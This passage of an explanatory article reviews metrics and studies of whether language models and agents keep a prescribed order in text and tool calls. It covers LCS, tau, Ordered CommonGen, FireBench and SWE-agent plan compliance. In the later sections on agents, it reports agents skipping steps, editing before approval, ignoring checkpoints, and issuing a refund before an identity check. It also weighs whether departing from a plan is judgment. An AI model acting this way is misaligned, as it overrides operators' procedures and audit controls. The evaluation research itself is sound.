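The scores in the paper's results have similar names to the rewards but different definitions. The strict reward uses the subsequence test, while the strict order score in the results requires identical sequences. The LCS score in the results is twice the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the combined length of both sequences. For o1's answer, this is 2 × 4/(19 + 4) = 0.35, whereas the graded reward is 1.

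More seriously, the paper's version of tau can't measure how badly an output is out of order. Before computing tau, the method matches actions from left to right and discards any match that would break the order. The remaining pairs are all in the right order, so by the published definition tau is 1 whenever at least two actions match and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example, the model's output puts "centrifuge" before "lyse", so the method keeps "centrifuge" and drops "lyse", and tau is 1. An ordinary tau over the four shared steps would be (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

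As in the recipe test, the models had to work out the procedure themselves, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean they disobeyed. Exact match also depends heavily on the procedure's length. GPT-4o's sequence was identical to the reference for 39.5% of procedures with fewer than four actions, but for only 9.1% of longer ones, which also had irrelevant actions among the choices. Its LCS measure fell much less, from 79.0% to 67.8%.

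### Repeated, merged and interchangeable steps

The metrics above work neatly when each step occurs once and has one correct place. Real outputs are often messier.

Suppose the shop's model apologises, asks for the order number, apologises again and then continues correctly, giving ABACDE. The LCS score is 1, and the output passes the strict test. Tau is computed from a single position for each step, so the evaluator has to choose which apology to count. Counting the first gives a tau of 1, and counting the second gives 0.8. If the plan itself repeats a step, as in "wash, remove, incubate, wash", the evaluator can label the washes separately, but must then decide which label each wash in the output gets. Sun and colleagues match each action to the next unused occurrence in the reference.

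A reply can also get full marks on an LCS score by repeating items in the wrong order. If it goes through the plan ABCDE backwards five times, it still contains ABCDE as a subsequence, with A taken from the first round, B from the second, and so on up to E from the fifth. Dividing by the combined length of both sequences, or reporting precision with a penalty for repeats, prevents this.

A response can also merge two steps into one sentence. "We're sorry about the kettle, so please send us your order number" carries out both A and B. If the checker assigns one label to each sentence, it will record ACDE and treat B as missing. Xu and colleagues instead give each fact the position of the clause that expresses it, so merged facts share a position and count as tied. With A and B tied and everything else in order, nine of the ten pairs are right and none is wrong. Tau is then 0.9 if the evaluator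 keeps the tie in the denominator and 1 if the evaluator leaves it out. Dividing the text more finely would avoid this tie, because the apology comes before the request.

Some plans have steps that can be done in more than one order. Anika and Miah tried to avoid such cases by having a language model select recipes that needed a strict order, which reduced 5,000 recipes to 1,740. The filter seems to have been imperfect. In their example recipe, for an apple and cheese casserole, the cook makes the topping in two steps and then puts the apples in a dish. Putting the apples in the dish first would work just as well, but it would lower position accuracy to 0.5 and tau to 0.73. The recipe also lists "serves 4-6" as its last step, though it isn't an action.

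A better approach is to state which orders are acceptable. If the shop doesn't mind whether the deadline or the phone line comes first, both ABCDE and ABCED are correct. An evaluator can compare the output with each permitted order and keep the best score, but the number of orders grows quickly. Eight steps with no fixed order allow 40,320. A simpler method is to compute tau using only the pairs whose order matters. With the shop's nine such pairs, ABCED scores 1 and BACDE scores (8 − 1)/9 = 0.78.

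### In-order and any-order matching for agents

Software for testing agents mostly uses pass-or-fail versions of these metrics. It compares the series of tool calls, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, that an agent makes before its final response. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* calls this series a trajectory. ADK, Google's kit for building agents, has three ways to match a trajectory against the expected calls: exact, in order and any order.

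Google Cloud's in-order match is 1 if the agent's trajectory contains all the reference calls in the same order, and 0 otherwise. This is a one-way subsequence test. If the reference is ABCDE, ABXCDE passes but ABCD fails, though ABCD would pass the two-way test used to train Thoth. Google Cloud's any-order match requires all the reference calls but ignores their order, so EDCBA also passes.

Running both tests distinguishes missing calls from reordered ones, which a single order score can confuse. An agent that passes the any-order test but fails the in-order test made every call, but in the wrong order. An agent that fails both left out at least one call, and its remaining calls may or may not be in order.

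Other tools make similar distinctions. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has a strict mode that requires the same tool calls in the same order and an unordered mode that allows them in any order. Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* gives a model judge tools that check for exact, in-order and any-order matches.

In-order matching can pass an agent that takes a harmful action too early. Suppose an agent must check a customer's identity, look up the order and then issue a refund. If it issues a refund immediately and then carries out all three steps as planned, including a second refund, it still passes, because the last three calls match the plan and the test ignores the extra one. LangChain recommends its strict mode for cases such as requiring a policy lookup before an agent authorises an action. Strict mode would catch the early refund, but it would also fail an agent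 for looking up the order twice. A narrower check, that no refund comes before the identity check, would catch the early refund and still allow the repeated lookup.

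## Do models keep a prescribed order in the text they write?

Models respond to instructions about order, but many follow them unreliably. In a 2025 test of 36 models, the best one put four given words into a sentence in the right order about three quarters of the time. Results from tests of longer texts and conversations ranged from 48% to 88%. These tests give the model the order, so they come closer to measuring obedience than the recipe and biology tests, where models had to work out the order themselves.

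### Four words in a fixed order

In CommonGen, an older test, a model receives a few everyday words, such as "dog", "catch", "throw" and "frisbee", and writes a sentence that includes them all. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) adapted this into Ordered CommonGen, which tests whether the model also uses the words in a given order. They arranged each of 192 sets of four nouns and verbs in all 24 possible orders, which gave 4,608 lists. They put each list into six prompt templates containing the phrase "in the specified order", making 27,648 prompts. As a control, they also ran the templates without that phrase.

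A program reduces each word in a sentence to its dictionary form, then checks whether the four required words appear in the prescribed order. If the order is "dog, catch, throw, frisbee", the sentence "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee" passes. "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it" has all four words but fails because "frisbee" comes before "throws".

The table shows eight of the 36 models. Plain coverage ignores order, while ordered coverage is the share of sentences with all four words in the right order.

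| Model | Plain coverage | Ordered coverage | Ordered coverage in the control | Ordered Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 98.9% | 74.4% | 19.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.3% | 66.8% | 19.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 53.3% | 23.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.2% | 50.3% | 25.6% | 51.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 79.9% | 49.5% | 46.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 95.0% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
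| Qwen2-0.5B | 53.8% | 30.8% | 31.7% | 57.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 77.4% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 25.4% |

Llama-3.1-405B did best. The phrase "in the specified order" raised its ordered coverage by 55 points, but about a quarter of its sentences still failed.

The control is important because models partly follow the order of a list even when they aren't told to. If the order had no effect, a sentence that used each word once would match it about 4% of the time (1 in 24). Every model in the table scored far above that in the control.

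Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-72B both had ordered coverage of about 50% when instructed to keep the order, but compared with the control, the instruction added 25 points to Qwen2.5-72B's score and only 3 to Phi-3-mini's. Phi-3-mini mostly used the words in the order given whether or not the prompt asked for it, which is convenient for the user but weak evidence that it follows instructions about order.

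The phrase raised ordered coverage in 29 of the 36 models, but by more than 20 points in only six. The six were GPT-4o and five open models with at least 32 billion parameters. Size isn't the whole explanation, since Llama-3.3-70B scored 66.8% and the earlier, equally large Llama-3.1-70B scored 41.2%.

### The Ordered Rate

The last column of the table needs care. Sakai and colleagues describe the Ordered Rate as the percentage of sentences that include every word and keep the order, but that is what ordered coverage measures. The published figures are a ratio:

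Ordered Rate = ordered coverage / plain coverage

For Llama-3.1-405B, this gives 74.44/98.91 = 75.26%, which matches the published figure. The Ordered Rate is therefore a conditional score, like the order scores in *Step-by-Step* that covered only complete sentences.

Of two models with the same ordered coverage, the one that leaves out more words gets the higher Ordered Rate. Qwen2-0.5B scores 57% and the far larger Qwen2-72B scores 34%, although Qwen2-72B includes far more of the words and has slightly higher ordered coverage. The instruction didn't improve Qwen2-0.5B's ordered coverage, which was a point higher in the control.

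Lists of four verbs, which are hard to fit into one sentence, show the same effect. Averaged over the 36 models, they had the lowest plain coverage (37%), the lowest ordered coverage (24%) and the highest Ordered Rate (64%) of any pattern of nouns and verbs.

The paper defines plain coverage as the average percentage of the required words that appear, but elsewhere treats it as the percentage of sentences that include all four. If every sentence had two of the four words, plain coverage would be 50% under the first definition and 0% under the second. The second definition is the only one under which the Ordered Rate is exactly the share of sentences containing all four words that also keep the order.

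### One sentence for every order

Changing the prescribed order doesn't change what some models write. With one of the templates, Gemma-2-2B received "dock", "dog", "jump" and "water" in all 24 orders and wrote the same sentence every time: "The dog jumped off the dock into the water." The sentence includes all four words, so plain coverage is 100%. But it matches only one of the 24 orders (dog, jump, dock, water), so ordered coverage is 1/24, or about 4%.

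Sakai and colleagues attribute such repetition to word orders that are common in the training data and override the instruction. This is plausible, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A model can do well on an ordinary list of required words by writing the most natural sentence, but a strong tendency to do so hurts its performance when the user wants an unusual order.

They also report the share of a model's sentences that are distinct. GPT-4o's share rose from 72% in the control to 87% with the instruction. However, a high share doesn't prove a model follows the order. Mixtral-8x7B had the highest share, at 99%, but the instruction had almost no effect on its ordered coverage. It nearly always wrote a new sentence when the list changed, but the new sentence seldom followed the new order.

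### Examples, prompt wording and reasoning

At least one of the 36 models succeeded on each of the 4,608 lists, so every order is possible, though some are awkward. Sakai and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt, with the answer "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." A model could get every list right by copying this pattern.

Llama-3.1-405B's ordered coverage rose from 74.4% to 87.8% with the example, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 66.8% to 75.8%. Most other models' scores fell, including Mistral-7B's, which dropped from 40.7% to 22.1%. Most models included more of the words than before, but they often wrote them in the order that suited a natural sentence instead of copying the pattern. The checker is also limited, because it would give full marks to a model that only listed the words it uses most often.

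The position of the list in the prompt may matter too. Average ordered coverage was 37% to 40% for the three templates that put the list before the instruction, and 29% to 32% for the three that put it after. The templates also differ in wording, so position may not be the only cause.

Reasoning before answering can greatly improve how well a model keeps a prescribed order. On one template, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had ordered coverage of 84.7%, compared with 43.3% for GPT-4o-mini. In the control, o1-mini scored 14.3%, so the instruction raised its coverage by about 70 points, more than for any other model. Writing a sentence with its words in an unusual order takes some planning, so a model that can draft and check the sentence first has an advantage.

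Another reasoning model, Marco-o1, did no better than Qwen2-7B, the model it is based on (33.3% against 34.2%). Marco-o1 had a higher Ordered Rate (42% against 38%) only because it left out more words, but the paper presents it as an improvement on the basis of that rate.

All of these models are well out of date, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer ones. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do much better, since they usually reason before they answer. Arize's test of long word lists can't show whether they do, because it didn't measure order.

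### Planned arguments and counselling sessions

In a longer text, each step can have its own sentence or more, so the order constrains the grammar less. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) describe a method for planning an argument in steps. For each step, a program chooses a subtopic, such as the success of existing bans on plastic, and a structure, such as giving an example. The program then starts the step with suitable words, such as "For example", and a language model writes the rest. Finally, the model combines its steps into a finished argument.

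A model judge, GPT-5-mini, found the planned order intact in 87.9% of 1,000 three-step arguments on plastic pollution. The model that wrote them was prompted to copy its own steps almost word for word and in sequence, which should have been easy, so a failure rate of about one in eight seems high.

Missing steps could explain many of the 121 failures in the 1,000 checks on order, because a judge that can't find a step may mark the order as wrong. The judge also checked whether each finished argument kept the planned subtopic and structure of every step, and about 309 of these 6,000 checks failed.

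The judge may also be inconsistent. It found the planned subtopic in 87.8% of the steps when it read them separately, but in 93.5% of cases when it read the finished arguments. Copying a step nearly word for word should rarely add a subtopic.

Qi and Inaba (2026), in *CounselTraj*, studied much longer plans. They wanted to expand short, artificial counselling conversations in Chinese into full sessions. Each plan is a series of dialogue acts, which are labels for what an utterance does, such as an open question, a reflection or a greeting. A language model wrote 600 sessions from these plans, and the same model then labelled the acts in the finished text. To compare the two sequences, Qi and Inaba computed:

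retention = length of the longest common subsequence / number of acts in the finished session

Retention was 57.7%. This measure divides by the length of the finished session, whereas the LCS score divides by the length of the plan. If the plan is ABCDE and the output is ABC, retention is 3/3 and the LCS score is 3/5. Retention is therefore more like precision than recall, because extra acts lower it but a session can omit most of the plan without lowering it.

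A retention of 57.7% can understate how well the model obeyed, because the prompt presents the plan as flexible guidance and the model may change an act to make the conversation more natural. Labelling errors also lower the figure. In an earlier check, labels from Gemini models and human annotators agreed only moderately, with Cohen's kappa between 0.54 and 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

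Some of the retention, however, is due to chance. Two long random sequences with labels about as varied as these would have a common subsequence roughly 40% of their length. The model evidently used the plan, but 57.7% retention is closer to what an unrelated plan would give than to a perfect match.

### Ten to fifteen questions in sequence

For a company that collects customer details through a chatbot, the order may be a firm requirement. Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *FIREBENCH*, tested this by having a model act as a support agent that must collect 10 to 15 pieces of information, such as a name, an email address and a date of birth. The agent has to ask for them in the exact order given, one at a time and in its own words, and must not ask anything else. A separate copy of the same model plays the customer and supplies the answers. A program then checks the conversation. These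 are the results from 200 trials:

| Model | Correct conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 63.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1, medium thinking | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.8% |

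With 200 trials, a gap of less than about 10 points between two models could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 leads the newer GPT-5.1 by much more than that. As with length limits, a model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it follows this kind of instruction. By late 2026, newer models had replaced most of those in the table.

A model can fail for reasons other than order, because the program also checks that the agent and customer take turns properly, that the agent reports each answer unchanged, and that no information leaks. The customer can also cause a failure, for instance by volunteering a detail before the agent asks for it. Since the same model plays both roles, the score doesn't show which role caused the failure.

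Reasoning made little difference here. The thinking version scored 2 points higher for Qwen3, 1 point higher for GPT-5.1 and 2 points lower for Kimi K2, differences that chance could easily explain. In Ordered CommonGen, by contrast, o1-mini scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning may have helped less here because asking the next question on a list takes almost no planning, and the difficulty may lie more in sticking to the procedure over a long conversation.

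### Why these percentages can't be ranked

It would be wrong to conclude from these studies that models keep order best in arguments, next best in conversations and worst in counselling sessions. Each percentage counts something different:

| Test | Result | What the percentage counts | Was the order compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered CommonGen | 74.4% for the best model | sentences with all four words in order | yes |
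| STATe-of-Thoughts | 87.9% | three-step arguments that a judge considers in order | yes |
| CounselTraj | 57.7% | acts in the finished session that match the plan in order | no |
| FireBench | 47.8% to 76.3% | conversations with 10 to 15 questions and no error | yes |

The number of steps alone has a large effect when a single error fails the whole output. Suppose GPT-4.1 has the same, independent chance of an error at every question in FireBench. To get 76.3% of conversations right, with an average of 12.5 questions, it must handle about 98% of questions correctly. At that rate, it would complete a three-step plan 94% of the time. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-120b, which got 47.8% of conversations right, would complete one 84% of the time. Real errors aren't fully independent, but much of the apparent gap between FireBench and STATe-of-Thoughts could come from the difference in plan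 length.

Partial credit can matter even more, since a reply that swaps two neighbouring steps of the shop's plan fails an exact match but still gets an LCS score of 80%.

Different judges can also give different percentages for the same outputs. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, had 17 models carry out customer-support procedures and gave every conversation to five model judges. To pass, a model had to follow the procedure closely and meet several other conditions, such as not claiming to have done something it hadn't. GPT-5.4 passed in 33.8% of conversations when GPT-5.5 was the judge and in 58.6% when Gemma-4-31B was. But all five judges ranked GPT-5.4 first, so comparing models is much safer when the same judge has marked them on the same test.

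## Do agents follow the action plan they are given?

Agents usually carry out only part of a prescribed plan. Coding agents in a large study skipped steps much more often than they reordered them. Having a plan helped them succeed, but the runs that followed it most closely were at best slightly more successful than the rest.

### A plan for fixing bugs

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,991 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and test code. In each run, the agent had to fix a bug described in a report from an open-source project. Most tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all much less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

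SWE-agent's standing instructions include a plan with four phases:

- N: navigate to the relevant files and read them
- R: reproduce the bug by writing a new test that fails
- P: patch the code
- V: validate the patch by running that test and further new ones

Nothing enforces this plan. The model sees it at the start and then chooses one action at a time. To find out how much the plan matters, Liu and colleagues tried eight settings:

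| Setting | Prescribed phases |
|---|---|
| Standard | N, R, P, V |
| No plan | none |
| No reproduction | N, P, V |
| No validation | N, R, P |
| Regression tests | run existing tests, N, R, P, V, run existing tests |
| Summary | N, R, P, V, summarise the changes |
| Reordered | N, P, R, V |
| Reminders | N, R, P, V, repeated to the agent every five steps |

A program labels each of the agent's actions with a phase. Opening the faulty file is navigation, and editing it is patching. In one of the paper's examples, writing and running a new test counts as reproduction before the edit and as validation after it. Running the project's existing tests is a separate kind of action, which the standard plan doesn't include.

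Liu and colleagues defend these labels by pointing out that the program builds on peer-reviewed tools. They acknowledge that sorting actions into phases may lose details, such as setting up the test environment. The labels also don't show how well the agent carried out a phase, so a test that misses the bug still counts as reproduction.

### The four compliance scores

The first score, phase compliance, is recall applied to kinds of action:

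phase compliance = plan phases that occur in the run / phases in the plan

The second, order compliance, uses only the first occurrence of each phase. The evaluator writes down the step at which each phase first occurs, in the order of the plan, and looks for the longest series of rising numbers, with gaps allowed:

order compliance = length of the longest rising series / phases in the plan

In the paper's example, an agent spends its first four steps on reproduction (R) before it navigates (N). The phases N, R, P and V first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence of these step numbers is 1, 8, 10 (or 5, 8, 10), which covers three of the four phases, so order compliance is 3/4. Order compliance is the LCS score with repeats removed, so repeating phases can't raise it.

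The third score, phase fidelity, penalises actions outside the plan:

phase fidelity = phases in the plan / kinds of phase in the plan, the run or both

An agent that completes the four phases and also runs existing tests has a fidelity of 4/5. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

overall compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

A geometric mean falls sharply when any of its parts is low. The first three runs below come from the paper, and the other two are invented. The overall score for the second is based on the assumption that it contains nothing outside the plan.

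| Run, by first occurrence | Phase | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, R, P, V | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R, N, P, V | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| N, P | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| V, P, R, N | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| N, R, P, V, existing tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The third run skips two phases but keeps the other two in order. It still loses half its order score, because the denominator includes the missing phases. The skipped phases therefore count against the run twice, and it gets the same overall score as one that completes all the phases in reverse order. Dividing order compliance by phase compliance removes the double counting. For the third run this gives 0.5/0.5 = 1, meaning every phase the agent carried out was in order.

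Fidelity counts kinds of action, so an extra kind, such as running existing tests, lowers the score by the same amount whether the agent does it once or fifty times. The score drops more when the plan is shorter, since one extra kind gives 4/5 with four phases but 3/4 with three.

Using only first occurrences also has a drawback. An agent that completes the plan and then edits the code again without validating the final patch has the sequence N, R, P, V, P, but still gets a perfect score.

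Suppose the shop's agent swaps the first two steps of the refund procedure (identity check, order lookup, refund). Its order compliance is 2/3 and its overall compliance is 0.87, but other evaluators would score the same mistake differently. *One Step at a Time* (2026) would count the run as following the procedure, because its measure requires only half of the expected tool calls, in any order. *AgentOrch* (2026) requires an identical sequence of calls, so the run would fail its order test. In *SIGIL* (2026), breaking an order rule fails every requirement attached to that rule. If the identity check and the lookup are attached to the rule, only the refund passes, and the score is 1/3.

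### Skipping more than reordering

These are the results for the standard plan on SWE-bench Verified. The first three scores are averages over the tasks each model solved:

| Model | Tasks solved | Phase | Order | Fidelity | Overall, solved | Overall, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
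| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

GPT-5 mini's order score of 0.72 is below 1 because the agent skipped phases, mostly reproduction. Its phase compliance also averaged 0.72. Order compliance can never exceed phase compliance in any run, so the equal averages mean that the agent kept the phases it carried out in order practically every time.

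The two DeepSeek models did reorder some runs, often by reproducing the bug before navigating. A misplaced phase lowers the order score by at least a quarter, so DeepSeek-V3's gap of 0.05 means it changed the order in at most about a fifth of its solved runs.

Devstral-small lost points almost entirely on fidelity. A fidelity of 0.80 means the agent took one extra kind of action, usually running the project's existing tests, which Liu and colleagues consider good practice. When they added this step to the plan, every model's fidelity rose to 1.00.

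### Changing the plan

A high compliance score may only mean that the plan matches what the agent would do anyway. Without any plan, Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction, and the DeepSeek models often went straight from navigation to patching.

The reordered plan gives the clearest test because it puts the patch before the reproduction. Devstral-small usually still reproduced the issue before patching. On the tasks it solved, its order compliance was 0.75, which is the score for a run that includes all four phases but swaps those two. Its overall compliance was 0.84, compared with 0.92 under the standard plan, so an overall score can stay high when an agent ignores the only instruction that changed. DeepSeek-V3 was more responsive and often patched straight after navigating, though it also tended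 to do that without a plan.

Removing a phase from the plan had some effect on what the agents did. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug even when the plan left out the reproduction phase, but less consistently than with no plan. The plan didn't forbid reproduction, so an agent that reproduced the bug wasn't clearly disobeying, although its fidelity fell.

Some models had more trouble following the plan when it included extra phases. When the plan called for running existing tests at the start and end, DeepSeek-V3's phase compliance on solved tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.56. Devstral-small carried out nearly all six phases but ran the first set of tests after navigation instead of before it. Adding a summary phase at the end changed little, except for DeepSeek-R1, which wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 413 tasks.

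Reminding the agents of the standard plan every five steps raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance and left compliance about the same for the other three models. All four solved more tasks with the reminders. These results fit the idea that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents accumulate after it, but a reminder also interrupts an agent that has strayed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting.

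On SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection that models are less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models often kept navigating and patching without reaching validation. This comparison uses only 31 tasks, which Liu and colleagues chose because at least one of the models had solved them with the standard plan. That choice inflates the standard plan's success rate relative to the other plans, so the results are more useful for measuring compliance than for comparing success rates.

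### Does following the plan help?

Liu and colleagues' compliance scores only weakly support their claim that following the plan helps all four agents. Overall compliance was higher on solved tasks by 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and by 0.02 for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-V3, but lower by 0.02 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini complied less when it succeeded on easy tasks (0.75 against 0.81) and more when it succeeded on hard ones (0.83 against 0.68).

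Such comparisons can mislead in either direction. An agent that fixes a simple bug immediately doesn't need to reproduce it, while one that struggles has more time to go through every phase of the plan. An agent that crashes early fails the task and also scores badly on compliance, even if disobedience didn't cause the failure.

Removing the plan gives better evidence. All four models then solved fewer tasks, though the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which tend to follow a similar plan anyway. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1 despite its low compliance, so a plan may help even an agent that doesn't follow it closely, perhaps by keeping it from submitting its first idea.

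The plan also made some results worse. GPT-5 mini solved 34 tasks without a plan that it had failed with one, and the other three models each solved 11 to 28. Because results vary between runs, Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and kept only the tasks with a consistent result, which left 4 to 16 per model. In the cases they inspected, the agent had followed the plan and written a reproduction test, but the test was wrong, and the agent kept changing its patch to fit it. Without a plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. It may have reasoned well or remembered the published fix from its training data.

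Overall, agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted validation, which it normally used to catch bad patches, but DeepSeek-V3 lost little from the same change. DeepSeek-R1 did worse partly because of malformed tool calls. It wrote them on 349 tasks when the plan omitted reproduction, and the runs ended after repeated errors. The change in wording disrupted its tool use, so these failures are weak evidence about whether the plan itself was good.

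### Disobedience or sound judgment

When Devstral-small reproduced a bug before patching it, it disobeyed the reordered plan but did what many programmers would recommend. A test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards is good evidence that the patch works, whereas a test written after the patch may have passed on the unpatched code too.

Liu and colleagues lean towards this second reading and conclude that agents put effective workflows ahead of the prescribed order. But habit explains the behaviour equally well, because Devstral-small used the same order under the standard plan and usually without a plan. To show judgment, an agent would have to follow good unfamiliar plans and depart from bad ones.

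An agent is often meant to follow a procedure rather than use its own judgment. *AgentOrch* argues that a company's operating procedure is part of the task, because a correct result reached another way can still break compliance or audit rules. If the shop's agent issues a refund before checking the customer's identity, it has taken a risk the shop had forbidden, even if the refund turns out to be correct.

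Current models seem to follow rules about the order of actions well when those rules are explicit. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking rules, such as checking identity before disclosing account details and screening a customer before a transfer. Three ways of running the agent produced no order violations in 144 episodes, and a fourth produced five. Each rule covers two actions and has an obvious purpose, which may make it easier to follow than a long workflow.

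Agents still fail to follow some longer workflows. In *AgentLens* (2026), at least 15 of 32 reviews of coding agents reported that the agent skipped or merged steps, made edits before approval, or failed to stop at a required checkpoint. One agent jumped from step 2 to step 8.

Success on the task can hide procedural violations. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect task score in 58 customer-service runs but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. Some of the rules were fairly minor, such as a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

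Newer coding agents show a similar gap. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents followed the written policies of 12 software projects. DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 93.4% of the bugs in one setup but met only 61.3% of the policies that applied. Across all models, about half of the violations happened before the agent packaged its final work, so a check of the finished patch would have missed them. Some violations happened because agents didn't know the policies, which they had to find themselves and searched for in only 28.9% of runs. Giving them the policies in a file raised compliance by about 9 points.

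### Plans that agents write for themselves

An agent might follow a plan more faithfully if it wrote the plan itself. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then carry it out one action at a time. A run passed only if every checkable step occurred in the declared order, though extra actions were allowed.

On three benchmarks of household, web and coding tasks, 12% to 45% of runs passed, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a fourth, also of web tasks, 42% to 68% passed. Pass rates were lower for longer plans. With Qwen3.6-35B on one set of web tasks, the rate was 31.5% for plans of four or five steps, 17.9% for six or seven, and 8.6% for eight to ten. A constant 77% chance of following each step would produce almost the same decline, so the model may not be worse at following individual steps in longer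 plans.

The pass rates are rough because people disagree about whether an action carries out a step. On 100 household runs, agreement between two human annotators had a kappa of only 0.35, and the checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Oota and colleagues also built programs that control the agent according to its type of plan. In their headline result, DeepSeek-V4's success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%, but that program carries out several different plans and picks the best outcome, so it gets more attempts. The program that takes the agent through one fixed plan is a fairer test of following a plan. It raised DeepSeek-V4's success to 56%, barely changed Qwen3.6's (54% to 55%), and raised Gemma-4-26B's from 15% to 52%. Enforcing a plan seems to help most when the model does badly by itself.

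### Enforcing the order during generation

A program can also prevent order errors while the model is writing its plan. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method for robots that do household tasks. When asked to put dishes in a dishwasher, the small model Llama 3 8B planned to pick up a mug and put it in the dishwasher without opening the door first. With Meta-Ctrl, the plan's first step was to open the dishwasher.

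The method works in four steps:

1. Before the model starts, a program turns the rules into two state machines, which are maps of what may follow what. One covers the spelling and format of the plan. The other covers its actions and tracks facts such as whether the dishwasher is open.
2. As the model writes, the program works out which actions the plan already contains and updates those facts.
3. For each possible next token, it multiplies the model's own probability by an estimate of the chance that the finished plan will satisfy every rule.
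4. It adds the token with the highest result.

In symbols, the score for a token is:

score = p(token | text so far) × p(rules satisfied | text so far, token)

If no valid plan can follow a token, the second factor is zero and the program never chooses it. Looking ahead also favours tokens that leave good ways to finish. Keeping format and actions in separate machines makes this practical, because a single machine for a typical task would need 107 terabytes of memory, while the two separate ones need 1.6 gigabytes in total.

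The table shows results on two simulated household benchmarks. A plan is executable if the simulator can carry out all of its actions.

| Method | VirtualHome: goal reached | Executable | BEHAVIOR: goal reached | Executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 10% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B with Meta-Ctrl | 90.4% | 97.7% | 34% | 89% |
| Search of the rules, no language model | 83.8% | 93.1% | 31% | 77% |
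| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 86.2% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.4% | 78.0% | 72% | 75% |

The small model's narrow lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on VirtualHome doesn't mean it became a better planner, because the state machine includes the goal as well as the rules, and searching it without any language model reached the goal 83.8% of the time. On BEHAVIOR, where the prompt contains much less information about what each object can do, the larger models reached the goal far more often.

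The guarantee covers only the rules in the state machine, and those rules can be wrong. They rejected 17 of the 100 reference plans on BEHAVIOR. When the rules make a task impossible, the method checks only the format, so it no longer guarantees the order of actions.

A valid plan can still fail when a robot carries it out. The state machine starts from the camera system's estimate of the scene, so if the camera system mistakes a closed dishwasher for an open one, a plan that relies on the open door still counts as valid. In 60 robot trials, all the plans were valid, but the robot completed only 51 of the tasks because it sometimes misidentified an object or failed to grasp it.

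A rule that an agent must reproduce a bug before patching it would have the same weakness, because it could ensure that some test came first but not that the test detected the bug. The method also needs the model's probabilities for each token, which providers of closed models generally don't supply in full. A shop that uses a closed model can still have its own software block refunds until the identity check succeeds.

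## What happens when constraints are combined, and does obedience cost quality?

A model that meets each constraint most of the time can still fail nearly every prompt that combines many of them. Adding constraints also tends to make answers somewhat worse. The drop in quality is generally smaller in stronger models, and part of it has other causes.

### Average scores and joint success

Suppose the shop's model keeps to the word limit in 90% of its replies, covers all the steps in 90% and gets the order right in 90%. These rates don't determine how often it does all three. If the same 10% of replies fail on everything, 90% are fully correct. If every failure falls in a different reply, 70% are fully correct. If the failures are independent, the figure is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%.

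*Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule:

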